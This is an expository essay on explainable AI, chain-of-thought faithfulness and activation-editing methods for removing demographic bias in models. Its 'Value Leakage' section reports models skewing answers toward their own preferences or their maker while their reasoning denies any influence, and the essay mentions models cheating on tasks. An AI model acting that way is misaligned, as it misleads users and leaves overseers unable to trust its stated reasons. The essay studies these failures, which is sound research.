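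Explanations contributed more to a study of COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, several teams trained networks to detect the disease using chest X-rays of infected patients from one source and uninfected patients from another. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, copied this approach and found that their networks lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from new hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but also the markers for left and right, arrows, the edges of the image and the position of the shoulders.

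The researchers then swapped the markers between an infected and an uninfected patient's X-rays. The network's predicted odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell by a factor of almost 300 for the infected one. Swapping random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the infected patients' images, also raised the odds.

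DeGrave and colleagues conclude that hospitals should not use such models without explanations, because testing at new hospitals can miss a shortcut that works everywhere. For example, networks can recognise a patient's sex at any hospital, so if more men than women had COVID-19, a network could gain accuracy from sex alone. This strongly supports looking inside the model as well as testing its accuracy. In their own study, though, the test at new hospitals showed that something was wrong, the maps suggested a cause, and the edited images confirmed it.

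Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes classifiers that each detect one property of an image, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a classifier can separate infected from uninfected patients, the dataset contains a shortcut. The method found sharpness and contrast shortcuts in a popular COVID-19 dataset assembled by computer scientists, but none in three curated by medical professionals. It doesn't require explaining a diagnostic model, but someone has to think of each property first.

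### Faults that nobody suspects

Explanations would be more useful if they could reveal problems that people had not thought of. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they can by planting spurious signals in training data. They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis in knees and identify dog breeds. In some training sets, they added a signal, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, to every image in one class. They counted a network as relying on the signal if adding it to images from other classes switched the prediction to the marked class more than 85 per cent of the time.

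All four attribution methods highlighted the tag when the researchers explained images that contained it. An engineer who suspected the tag could find it this way. Someone who didn't suspect it might examine only untagged images, whose maps can't highlight a tag. All four methods performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

The attribution methods also produced false alarms, partly highlighting the tag for networks that did not rely on it. A saliency map that highlights an irrelevant feature therefore does not prove that the network uses it. The COVID-19 researchers avoided this problem by editing the markers and checking that the output changed.

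Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). These were the median answers for a classifier that relied on a spurious signal:

| Explanation | Not told about possible spurious signals | Told |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (saliency maps) | 3 | 3 |
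| Most influential training images | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 3 | 2 |

TCAV measures how sensitive a prediction is to a concept, such as stripes, that the user defines with examples. Only its users clearly rejected the faulty classifier, and only after the researchers had told them what to look for. Still, all three explanations lowered the faulty classifier's median rating from 4 to 3 among people who hadn't been warned. Unwarned people who used saliency maps or TCAV gave a sound classifier a median of 4, so the explanations may have raised some justified doubt about the faulty one, even though they didn't lead people to reject it.

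*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to measure whether explanations can detect unknown spurious correlations and, contrary to the negative conclusion, argues that some may be effective. However, a measurable difference between explanations of faulty and sound models doesn't necessarily show that a person would notice the difference or know what it meant.

Bias is harder to diagnose when experts can't see the feature the network is using. In 2022, Judy Gichoya and colleagues reported that neural networks could recognise a patient's race from X-rays, although radiologists could not see how. If a diagnostic network used this information, a saliency map might highlight the lungs, and a radiologist would probably find that reassuring. The map shows where the network responded, but not which property of that region it used. An auditor could still discover a harmful effect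 without an explanation, by comparing the network's error rates across racial groups.

### Whether explanations can certify a fair process

A regulator may want assurance that a model doesn't discriminate, as well as help finding its faults. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods* (Vale, El-Sharif and Ali, 2022) compares what explanations provide with what European Union non-discrimination law requires. It argues that post-hoc methods are often useful but can't be the only guarantee of fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions. According to a summary from the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, this is partly because the methods aren't designed to show whether outcomes are equal, which is essential under this law, and because they are too unstable and inaccurate to prove that discrimination is absent. People can also deliberately make an unfair model's explanations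 look fair.

Popoola and Sheppard make a stronger claim, that post-hoc methods are "structurally incapable of certifying procedural fairness". They define an explanation method E as fair if, among people with the same task-relevant features, the distribution of explanations is the same in every group:

P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = a) = P(E(X) | X_rel = x, A = b),

where X_rel excludes the protected attribute and its proxies. Their proposition is that, for any post-hoc method that sees only a model's inputs and outputs, there is a fair model and an unfair one for which the method produces the same distribution of explanations. An auditor with only the explanations could not tell them apart.

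The proposition doesn't quite fit the definition. Under the definition, fairness depends on the explanations themselves, but the proof sketch describes two models that get the same explanation for every input the method examines. Both models would therefore be fair or both unfair on those inputs. The argument works only if "unfair" refers to how the model actually treats applicants, which is a sensible meaning but not the one Popoola and Sheppard formalise.

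The proof also assumes that the two models agree on every input the explanation method uses but differ on real applicants. This assumption fails if the auditor can run the deployed model on any input, including real applicants' records. Suppose the model takes group as an input, and changing only the group would reverse the decision for 1 per cent of applicants. An auditor who tried this on 500 randomly chosen applicants would have about a 99.3 per cent chance (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰) of finding at least one such case. If no decision changed, the auditor could be confident that direct dependence on group was rare, though not that it never occurred.

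An auditor who can query the model freely can therefore answer many practical questions about its behaviour despite the proposition. The auditor would rely on direct tests, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and would not need an attribution method. The auditor would also have to know that the model under test is the one the bank uses, which no number of queries can establish.

Even unlimited querying can't settle every question about how a model reaches its decisions. One network might infer an applicant's group from the neighbourhood and penalise group b. Another might penalise the neighbourhood without representing group. If the two always gave the same outputs, no query could distinguish them, though examining their internals might. The difference matters for procedural fairness only if procedural fairness concerns a model's internal steps, and not just how its decisions depend on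 its inputs.

Popoola and Sheppard also describe a causal barrier. Real data record each person as a member of only one group, so they don't show what would have happened if that person had belonged to another. This is an obstacle to assessing counterfactual fairness, because the person's other features might also have been different. An auditor can still test a model's direct use of group by changing the recorded group and running the model again.

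In the neighbourhood example, an auditor could establish with a few queries that changing an applicant's neighbourhood always changes the decision and changing their group never does. But the auditor would have to study the housing market to find out whether a refused member of group b would have lived in the favoured neighbourhood had they belonged to group a.

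## Biases that language models leave out of their stated reasons

If the bank used a large language model to decide on loans, the auditor could ask it for its reasons. Many language models also write a chain of thought before they answer, which reads like an explanation of the decision. But if the text never mentions an applicant's religion, the auditor can't tell whether religion played no part or the model left it out.

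Miles Turpin and colleagues showed in 2023 that language models can leave biases out of the reasons they give for their answers. They gave GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 multiple-choice questions preceded by worked examples, and put the right answer to every example in the same position. The models then often chose the option in that position, even when it was wrong. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by as much as 36 per cent, and that the models wrote detailed arguments for their wrong answers without mentioning the position.

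### Why the text can differ from the computation

A language model produces text one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the prompt and everything the model has written so far. A chain of thought can therefore affect the answer that follows it. But the prompt also affects both the answer directly and which arguments the model writes, and nothing in this process guarantees that the chain of thought will mention every influence on the answer.

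Barez and colleagues add that models often reach an answer by running several computations in parallel, while a chain of thought describes one sequence of steps. In one case they review, researchers traced the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59. The model combined ordinary addition with something like a lookup table for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60. When the researchers asked how it got the answer, the model described only the method taught in schools, adding the digits and carrying the one.

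Other researchers have put a suggested answer in the prompt and checked whether the model acknowledges using it. In one 2025 study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged using it about 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 per cent.

People still rely on chains of thought as explanations. Barez and colleagues used a language model to classify 1,000 papers on chain of thought from 2024 and 2025. It classified 217 of them (about 22%) as having a method or safety argument that depended on the text reflecting a model's actual computation. The share was higher in medicine, at 14 of 35 papers (40%).

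### How to find an unverbalised bias

An unverbalised bias is one that changes a language model's decisions but is not cited in its stated reasons. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, turned this into a test. They take a concept, such as the applicant's religion, and make two versions of each application that differ only in that concept. A flipped pair is one where the model accepts one version and rejects the other. The concept is an unverbalised bias if it meets two conditions:

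- Influence: significantly more pairs flip in one direction than in the other.
- Omission: the model cites the concept as a reason in no more than 30 per cent of the flipped pairs.

"Bias" here has its descriptive sense, so whether a bias is unfair is a separate question. The procedure is automatic:

1. Show a language model 30 of the applications and ask it to propose concepts that might sway a decision. It doesn't see any of the decisions.
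2. Have another language model write the two versions of each application.
3. Have a third check a sample of the pairs, and drop the concept if more than a quarter of them differ in some other way that could matter.
4. Run the model under test on the original applications, and drop any concept that it cites in more than 30 per cent of its responses.
5. Run it on about 200 pairs, then on progressively more. Drop concepts that it cites too often when decisions flip, and those with almost no chance of reaching significance.
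6. Report the remaining concepts whose effects are statistically significant.

Some pairs will flip even if the concept has no effect, because a language model's output is partly random and the same application can get different decisions on different runs. These chance flips should go in each direction about equally often. McNemar's test checks whether the imbalance between the two directions is too large to be chance.

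Suppose the bank tests 2,500 pairs. In 150 of them the model approves only the version with a minority religion, and in 60 it approves only the version with a majority religion. The test statistic is

(150 − 60)² / (150 + 60) = 8,100 / 210 ≈ 38.6.

If religion had no effect, a value this large would occur less than once in a billion tests. The effect size is (150 − 60) / 2,500, so the model approves applicants with a minority religion 3.6 percentage points more often. The other 2,290 pairs, where the decision stayed the same, count towards the effect size but not the test statistic.

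Testing many concepts creates the same risk of false positives as in the dead salmon experiment, so Arcuschin and colleagues divide the usual 5 per cent threshold by the number of concepts they test. With 100 concepts, the statistic would have to exceed about 12.1 instead of 3.84, which it easily does in the invented example.

### What the models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models on choosing job candidates to interview (1,336 résumés), approving loans (2,500 synthetic applications) and admitting students to a university (1,500 synthetic applications). The models were Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1, Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemini 2.5 Flash, QwQ-32B and two sizes of Gemma 3 (12B and 27B).

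They found 52 unverbalised biases, whose effects averaged 3.4 percentage points and ranged from 1.5 to 6.0. Some are the same bias tested in different ways, for example by changing a candidate's pronouns or first name. All the gender biases favoured women, and all the racial, ethnic and religious ones favoured minorities. Six concerned language. The gender and race results agree with an earlier résumé study by Adam Karvonen and Samuel Marks, who chose the attributes by hand.

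| Model and task | What the model favoured | Effect (points) | Cited when decisions flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority ethnicity | 6.0 | 1.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B, loans | Formal tone | 4.4 | 2.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, admissions | Women | 4.3 | 10.9% |
| QwQ-32B, hiring | Fluency in Spanish | 4.0 | 11.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, loans | Minority religion | 3.7 | 12.4% |
| Gemma 3 12B, loans | Flawless English | 3.5 | 1.0% |

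One pair of loan applications had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 did not cite religion in its response to either application. It rejected one, treating the applicant's debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable concern, and approved the other, reasoning that the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio.

Another pair of loan applications described a janitor who earned $156,564 a year. When the application identified him as Caucasian, the model wrote that this income was implausible for a janitor and raised the possibility of fraud. When it identified him as African American, the model called the same income strong and approved the loan.

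A loan officer who read any one of these responses would have seen an ordinary financial argument. The researchers found the bias by changing the applications and counting the decisions, and they read the reasoning only to check whether it cited the concept. A single contradictory pair is weak evidence because the model might have changed its decision by chance, so the evidence that religion mattered comes from the imbalance across 2,500 pairs.

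Arcuschin and colleagues also tested the method on biases they had planted by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour or reject certain loan applicants, either secretly or openly. The method detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly excluded all 40 open ones.

### Limits of the method

The edited applications may differ in more than the intended concept. The automatic check removed 235 of 556 proposed concepts for this reason. For example, when the editing model shortened a résumé, it also deleted accomplishments, so an apparent preference for longer résumés might have been a preference for better candidates.

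Some concepts that passed look doubtful too. In the published example for formal tone, the casual applicant wants a holiday to "just relax and have some great times", while the formal one wants a "much-needed" holiday with family. The model may have responded to the stated need or the family instead of the tone. The gender edits are cleaner, since they mostly change names and pronouns.

Under the chosen threshold of 30 per cent, a concept that the model cites in 29 per cent of flipped pairs counts as unverbalised and one that it cites in 31 per cent does not. The exact threshold matters little in practice, because models cited most concepts either very rarely or more than half the time. Deciding what counts as citing a concept is a harder problem. A language model made these judgements, and it agreed with human annotators on 84 per cent of a sample of 100.

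The definition also treats a concept as cited when the model mentions it only to dismiss it. Grok 4.1 Fast often noted applicants' demographics and sometimes added that they were irrelevant to the loan. If religion affected its decision anyway, the method would still drop religion as a verbalised concept, even though Grok's stated reasons would have misled a reader. Grok's short list of unverbalised biases therefore doesn't show that it was less biased than the other models.

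The effect size estimates are less certain than the test results suggest. Only 35 of the 52 effects have 95 per cent confidence intervals that exclude zero, probably because the formula for the intervals treats the two sets of applications as unrelated samples, whereas McNemar's test uses the pairing. The method also can't find a bias that no person or model has proposed.

### Answers that favour the model's own preferences

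Tests with planted hints have become less useful because recent models often ignore the hints. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) looked instead for cases where a model's own values influence its answers against the user's wishes. They define "values" as preferences that follow some general principle, such as favouring morally good outcomes or the company that made the model.

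In one test, the user asks for the most accurate possible estimate of an obscure quantity, such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user adds that an estimate above a threshold will send money to a good cause and one below it to a bad cause, or the reverse. The threshold is the model's own median answer without the bet, so an unbiased model's estimates should favour the good cause half the time. Estimates from Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro favoured it about 90 per cent of the time, and those from GPT-5.6 about 58 per cent.

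In one run, Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million spots in its reasoning, but only an answer below 40 million would help the good cause. It revised the estimate to 52.6, 48, 41 and finally 36 million, while repeatedly writing that it was ignoring the bet. An open-weight Qwen model, by contrast, wrote that it should aim for the side that supported the good cause.

Nobody can tell from one answer whether it was biased, so Betley and colleagues calculated the share of biased answers from the overall results. Suppose 90 per cent of answers land on the good side, when 50 per cent would have done so without the bias. The bias then changed the outcome for 40 of the 50 per cent that would have landed on the bad side, or 80 per cent of them, and they infer that 80 per cent of all answers were biased. They then assume that the biased answers were the ones with the most candid reasoning. Even on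 this generous assumption, much of the bias in Claude models came from answers whose reasoning denied any influence.

Other tests were closer to ordinary use. In one, a user considering a job offer asked for research on how much interesting work matters. Claude Fable 5 cited a paper about making dull jobs more interesting in 50 per cent of its responses when the offer came from Anthropic, its maker, but in 15 per cent when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. It mentioned a possible conflict of interest in over half of its responses about Anthropic offers. Most of the other models almost never did this. In another test, GPT-5.5 had to pick randomly between two leisure activities, and its choices closely followed the preferences it had stated elsewhere (correlation 0.82).

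These results don't rank the models fairly. Betley and colleagues developed most of the tests on Claude models, and a model with no preference between a test's two outcomes would look unbiased regardless of how it handles the preferences it does have. They also saw only summaries of the reasoning for most closed models. They checked the full reasoning text for Claude Opus 4.8 on the giraffe task and others like it, and the model almost never acknowledged the bet's influence.

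### Whether reasoning step by step reduces bias

Even if a chain of thought is a poor report of a model's reasons, writing one might make the model's decision fairer. *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (Pearman, Osborne and colleagues, 2026) tested this for gender bias with five open models and four sets of questions. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, its opposite and "cannot be determined", which was always correct.

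On one set of questions, reasoning step by step raised Llama-8B's share of correct answers from 43 to 76 per cent and Mistral-7B's from 64 to 95 per cent. But on another set, it lowered the share for QwQ, a model trained for reasoning, from 85 to 68 per cent. Some chains of thought were logically coherent but still ended in a biased answer.

Pearman and colleagues also trained probes to predict from a model's activations whether it would choose the stereotyped answer. The probes mostly succeeded with or without a chain of thought, and the researchers conclude that the reasoning makes only a superficial difference. The probes are weak evidence for this, because the activations have to contain information about the model's choice whether or not gender bias produced it.

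Two newer studies also give mixed results. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026) found that chain of thought increased measured social bias when questions compared groups directly, but made little difference when each group appeared alone. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested for a preference for options in a certain position, the kind of bias Turpin and colleagues had exploited, and found it was stronger with a chain of thought than without one in all four small models tested.

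### When stated reasons are informative

A model can leave out an influence without giving false reasons. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that hint tests count incomplete reasoning as unfaithful, although any short text must omit part of a large computation. In some of the models they studied, more than half of the chains marked unfaithful by hint tests were faithful according to other tests. When models had room to write more, they mentioned the hint up to 90 per cent of the time in some settings. An unmentioned hint can also affect the answer by changing the steps in the chain of thought.

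Stated reasons should be most informative when the model can't reach its answer without writing them out. In a long calculation, for example, a model may need to write down intermediate results to use later. Barez and colleagues accept that the text can then be part of the computation, and they cite research in which chains of thought revealed that models were cheating on complex tasks. But a model can often decide on a loan without writing anything first, so its stated reasons may have little to do with the decision. Even on a hard task, the steps a model needs to write down may not include everything that influenced its answer. Some models also do better when they write meaningless filler before answering, so an improvement from writing first doesn't prove that a model is using the content of its text.

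The best evidence for stated reasons comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models to make and explain yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a patient had heart disease. Other language models then predicted how each model would judge a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

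(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If explanations raised accuracy from 80 to 85 per cent, the score would be 25 per cent. The actual scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer, even when those models were stronger. This suggests that models have some information about their own decisions that an outside observer lacks.

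However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led every predictor to the wrong answer. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the genders, it chose to swerve.

This study is compatible with the loan results, because an explanation can help predict most decisions and still omit a bias. In the invented example of 2,500 pairs, someone who assumed that religion made no difference would correctly predict that the decision stayed the same in 2,290 of them, or about 92 per cent. The bias would hardly lower their accuracy but would still give one group of applicants a higher approval rate.

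Larger models may give better reasons. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit an input so that their own prediction would change, and found that the success rate rose by 12 points with each doubling in model size. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved with size in two families of open models, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3, but showed no clear trend among closed models. Training for reasoning may not help with biases like those in the loan task. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B with a model built on the same base without that training, and found three unverbalised biases in each.

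Developers could instead train models to give more complete reasons. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a chain of thought if it helps another model predict the answer to a changed version of the input. In one example, a model had followed the user's opinion on a moral question without saying so. After the training, it gave its reasons for answering "yes", then wrote that it was deferring to the user and answered "no". The training made the influence visible, but the model still gave the answer the user favoured.

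## Removing a bias by editing a model's internals

The third premise of the bias argument is that developers can remove a bias once someone has found it. A bank that keeps its applicants in a table can delete the column for race and retrain, although proxies may preserve the gap. A language model that reads résumés has no such column. It can infer race from a first name or a college, and the same network also performs the model's other tasks. Some researchers have therefore tried to edit the network's activations while it runs, changing the information about race or gender and as little else as possible.

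### Concepts as directions

At each layer, a language model's activation for a piece of text is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space, and many researchers think that concepts correspond to directions in this space. If v is a vector of length 1 that points in the direction for "female", the projection of an activation h on v,

⟨h, v⟩ = h₁v₁ + h₂v₂ + … + h_d v_d,

measures how strongly the concept is present. Anderson, Wang and Visweswaran (2026), in *A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering*, add a caveat. Networks can represent more concepts than they have dimensions by using directions that are almost, but not quite, at right angles. The direction that researchers find for gender may then carry other information too, and an edit to it could disturb that information.

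In 2016, before today's language models, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues tried to reduce gender bias in word embeddings, which represent each word as a fixed list of numbers. They subtracted the numbers for "she" from those for "he", did the same for similar pairs, and found the main direction the differences shared. They then removed the component along this direction from words that are not gendered by definition, such as the names of most occupations, but left it in words such as "grandmother". Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg later found that stereotyped words still clustered together after this change, as Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025) recount in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*.

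*LEACE* (2023) proved that this kind of erasure stops linear classifiers from predicting a person's group from the activations any better than a constant guess, by any convex measure of error, if and only if it makes the groups' average activations equal. Part of the reason is that a linear classifier computes a weighted sum of the activation's numbers, so two groups with the same average activation also have the same average score. The paper also gives a formula for the smallest edit that makes the averages equal.

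Steering uses the same directions to push a model towards a concept instead of erasing it. *Representation Surgery* (2024) showed that the smallest linear edit that moves one group's average onto another's is a shift by the difference between the two averages.

### Affine concept editing

Erasing a direction sets every projection on it to zero, which may be far from the values the network normally produces. Affine concept editing moves every projection to the midpoint between two groups instead. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used it on race and gender. At each layer, the steps for race are:

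1. Run the model on texts about White people and texts about Black people, and average the activations for each group. Call the averages r₊ and r₋.
2. Subtract one average from the other and divide each coordinate by its standard deviation σ, so that coordinates with a large spread count for less: d = (r₊ − r₋) / (σ + 0.0001). The small constant prevents division by zero.
3. Rescale d to length 1. This gives the unit direction u.
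4. Find the midpoint of the two groups' projections: b = ½(⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩).
5. Whenever the model runs, replace each activation v with v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b)u.

Suppose activations had only two coordinates, the group averages were (2, 1) and (0, 1), and both standard deviations were 1. The difference between the averages is (2, 0), so u = (1, 0). The averages have projections of 2 and 0, so the midpoint is b = 1. The edit moves an activation of (1.7, 0.4) to (1, 0.4), and it moves (0.2, 0.4) to the same point, so the next layer receives the same input in both cases. The edit doesn't change the second coordinate, which might carry something useful such as years of experience.

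### A test on résumés

Karvonen and Marks took 111 real résumés from people in information technology and made versions that differed only in names and pronouns. They asked language models whether to interview each candidate and compared the interview rates. Every prompt included one of four instructions against bias. With short prompts like those in earlier studies, the four open models they tested showed racial gaps in interview rates of less than 2 percentage points.

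The gaps grew when the researchers added details that a real employer might include. With the company's name, the job's locations and text from Meta's careers page, the gap for Mistral Small 24B rose from 2 to 11 points. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points with the same material. Asking these commercial models to reason briefly before answering removed the gaps, but they returned when the researchers also told the models to accept only the top 10 per cent of candidates. The largest gaps were about 12 points.

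Whenever a gap appeared, it favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. The gaps were about as large after the researchers deleted the passages about diversity from Meta's page, so those passages probably don't explain them.

The instructions against bias were explicit. In one of them, the models were told that discrimination either for or against historically disadvantaged groups would have legal consequences. *Bias after Prompting* (2025) similarly found that none of the prompting strategies tested worked consistently across models, and in *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026), asking models for a rationale slightly increased the average disparity between groups. An employer could not have caught the problem by reading the models' reasons, because the models did not mention these biases in them.

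Removing names from the résumés would not have been enough either. Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous résumés with one added line about membership of a college's alumni network. The models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, both historically Black institutions, over candidates from Georgetown and Emory.

They then applied affine concept editing to the four open models, at every layer and every position in the text. They computed the directions from short artificial scenarios written for an earlier study, not from the résumés. The edit reduced the gaps to less than 1 point in most cases and less than 2.5 points in all. It also worked on the college résumés, even though the race direction came from texts that signalled race in other ways. This is good evidence that the direction captures something general about how these models represent race, not just a list of names.

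The edit's side effects varied by model. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. The last two columns show how the edit changed the share of candidates each model accepted.

| Model | MMLU before | MMLU after | Change in acceptance, short prompts | Change in acceptance, realistic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% | 79.8% | −1.4 points | −6.8 points |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% | 75.2% | −0.3 points | −0.3 points |
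| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% | 76.2% | +1.8 points | +3.6 points |
| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% | 69.5% | −0.7 points | +13.5 points |

The Gemma-3 models were the most fragile. They stopped giving valid answers when the researchers set the projections to zero instead of the midpoint.

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of the bias. That can't fully explain the result for Gemma-3 12B, whose acceptance rate rose 13.5 points, from 53.5 to 67 per cent. If two groups are the same size, raising one by 12 points to match the other adds 6 points to the overall rate. Closing a 12-point race gap and a 12-point gender gap this way would therefore add at most 12 points. The edit probably also made the model less selective, which an employer would want to know before using the edited model.

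### Weaker results elsewhere

Karvonen and Marks contrast their results with those of Nguyen and Tan (2025), who studied two smaller models in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*. To find a set of dimensions that encoded race, Nguyen and Tan copied part of the model's activation for one applicant into its activation for another, and searched for the part that changed the decision as if the applicant's name had changed. For Gemma 2B, using 500 of the model's 2,048 dimensions worked best. Replacing each applicant's values in these dimensions with the average across races reduced the measured bias by 58 per cent in university admissions and 38 per cent in hiring.

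Removing the dimensions altogether made the hiring model reject everyone. Rejecting everyone counts as zero bias when bias is measured by comparing acceptance rates, so Nguyen and Tan also reported how much the overall rate changed. Their averaging method was sensitive to formatting. When they presented the admissions profiles as bulleted lists instead of sentences, the method cut the acceptance rate from 41 per cent to 4 per cent.

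The two studies used different models, edited different layers and moved the activations to different values. Nobody has varied these one at a time, so it isn't clear why one edit carried over to new prompts and the other didn't.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) describes turning 29 sparse autoencoder features of Claude 3 Sonnet up and down. Within a moderate range, this left the model's general abilities mostly intact. But turning up a feature that was active in discussions of gender bias worsened the gender bias score by 10 per cent and the age bias score by 13 per cent. A feature labelled anti-abortion shifted the model's answers about immigration by 21.6 points, while a feature about immigration shifted them by only 3.9.

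More encouragingly, steering with two features associated with neutrality and multiple perspectives reduced bias scores in all nine categories tested. In preliminary tests on political questions, though, prompting was about as precise as steering. Anthropic notes that a feature's label describes the text in which the feature is active, which may not match the effect of turning it up. This is a problem for the bias argument, because a developer who chooses a feature by its label is relying on an explanation that may not predict what the edit will do.

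Side effects also appear with simpler edits. Chand and colleagues tried four ways of reducing one stereotype at a time in ten language models, including removing a bias direction from the last few layers. Reducing one kind of bias often increased another or made the model less coherent. *DSO* (2025) found that existing steering methods could reduce a model's overall tendency to stereotype without consistently reducing its bias within each occupation. The two measures can differ because a model that always picked the man for both surgeons and nurses would follow no stereotype overall but be biased in both occupations.

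Improvements may also be specific to the benchmark used for tuning. Siddique, Khalid and colleagues, in *Shifting Perspectives*, tuned steering vectors on one bias benchmark and improved results by 12.8 per cent on that benchmark but by only 1 per cent on another. Some of the evidence for steering is much weaker. Dubey (2025), in *Activation Steering for Bias Mitigation*, reports success with GPT-2 Large based on three sample completions, one of which still said that women should always let men go first.

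### Bias that doesn't show in decisions

Fuentes and Mueller (2026), in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, argue that tests of a model's decisions can miss biases inside it. They subtracted a model's average activation on sentences by novices ("I'm just starting to learn about this topic") from its average on sentences by experts, and called the result an expertise direction. Pushing activations along this direction changed the model's hiring decisions. Llama-3-8B, for example, normally accepted 95 per cent of candidates, but only 41 per cent when the researchers pushed its activations towards "novice".

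Fuentes and Mueller then compared candidates who differed in race and gender. Projections on directions that could influence hiring differed between groups, although hiring rates did not differ significantly. They suggest that these hidden differences could affect decisions in other circumstances. The résumé study makes this plausible, since its models looked fair until the prompts became realistic. But Fuentes and Mueller did not show that the internal differences predict later unfairness, and the expertise direction is an imperfect guide to hiring because rejected candidates in Llama-3-8B often scored higher on it than accepted ones. They also didn't propose a way to remove the differences.

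Karvonen and Marks looked for an early warning of this sort. Models seemed to become more biased under realistic prompts when more of the features that most influenced their decisions were related to race and gender. The researchers had too few models, and too many ways of running the analysis, to draw a firm conclusion.

### What a linear edit leaves behind

Affine concept editing doesn't always remove even the linear traces of a concept. Suppose the difference between the group averages is (2, 2), and the standard deviations of the two coordinates are 1 and 2. Step 2 turns the difference into (2, 1), so the edit works along a direction slightly different from the one that separates the averages. After the edit, the averages still differ by

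(2, 2) − 1.2 × (2, 1) = (−0.4, 0.8).

The theorem in *LEACE* implies that a linear classifier could still use this difference. Not dividing by the standard deviations would avoid the problem, but Karvonen and Marks divided by them because doing so reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models.

Making the averages equal would still not remove all information about the group. Suppose a coordinate is always 1 for one group, and is 0 or 2 equally often for the other. Both groups average 1, yet a rule that checks whether the coordinate equals 1 identifies the group every time. A neural network's later layers are nonlinear and could learn such a rule. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) notes that nonlinear probes can still recover attributes after linear erasure. *Obliviator Reveals the Cost of Nonlinear Guardedness in Concept Erasure* (Akbari, Afshari and Boddeti, 2026) describes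 a method that also protects against nonlinear classifiers. The method makes the activations less useful for other tasks, though the loss is smaller when the model represents concepts more separately.

How much the leftover information matters depends on the goal. A hospital that shares activations with outsiders needs to worry about anything a determined person could extract from them. An employer needs the model's decisions not to depend on race, and a model may carry information about race without using it. Karvonen and Marks aimed only at fair decisions, and their low gaps are direct evidence that the edit worked on the résumés and prompts they tried. Because some information about race remains, nobody can guarantee the same result on every other prompt.

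### Equal pairs and unequal groups

A model that gives the same decision to any two résumés that differ only in the applicant's race may still accept one group more often than another. Suppose a model would interview 40 per cent of White applicants and 30 per cent of Black applicants based on their résumés alone, but a preference for Black applicants raises their rate to 40 per cent. An edit that removes the preference stops race from affecting the decisions but opens a gap of 10 points between the groups. Someone who thinks race should never influence a decision would call this an improvement, while someone who judges the model by demographic parity would say the edit had made it unfair.

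He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, proved that a related conflict affects erasure itself. To see why, suppose that 60 per cent of group a and 40 per cent of group b would repay a loan. Along some direction, the activations of people who would repay average 10, and those of people who wouldn't average 0, whichever group they belong to. The average is then 6 for group a and 4 for group b. In general,

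difference between groups = (difference in repayment rates) × (difference between good and bad borrowers),

which here is 0.2 × 10 = 2. An edit can make the group averages equal in two ways. It can bring good and bad borrowers together, so that a linear classifier can no longer predict repayment, or it can make equally good borrowers look different depending on their group.

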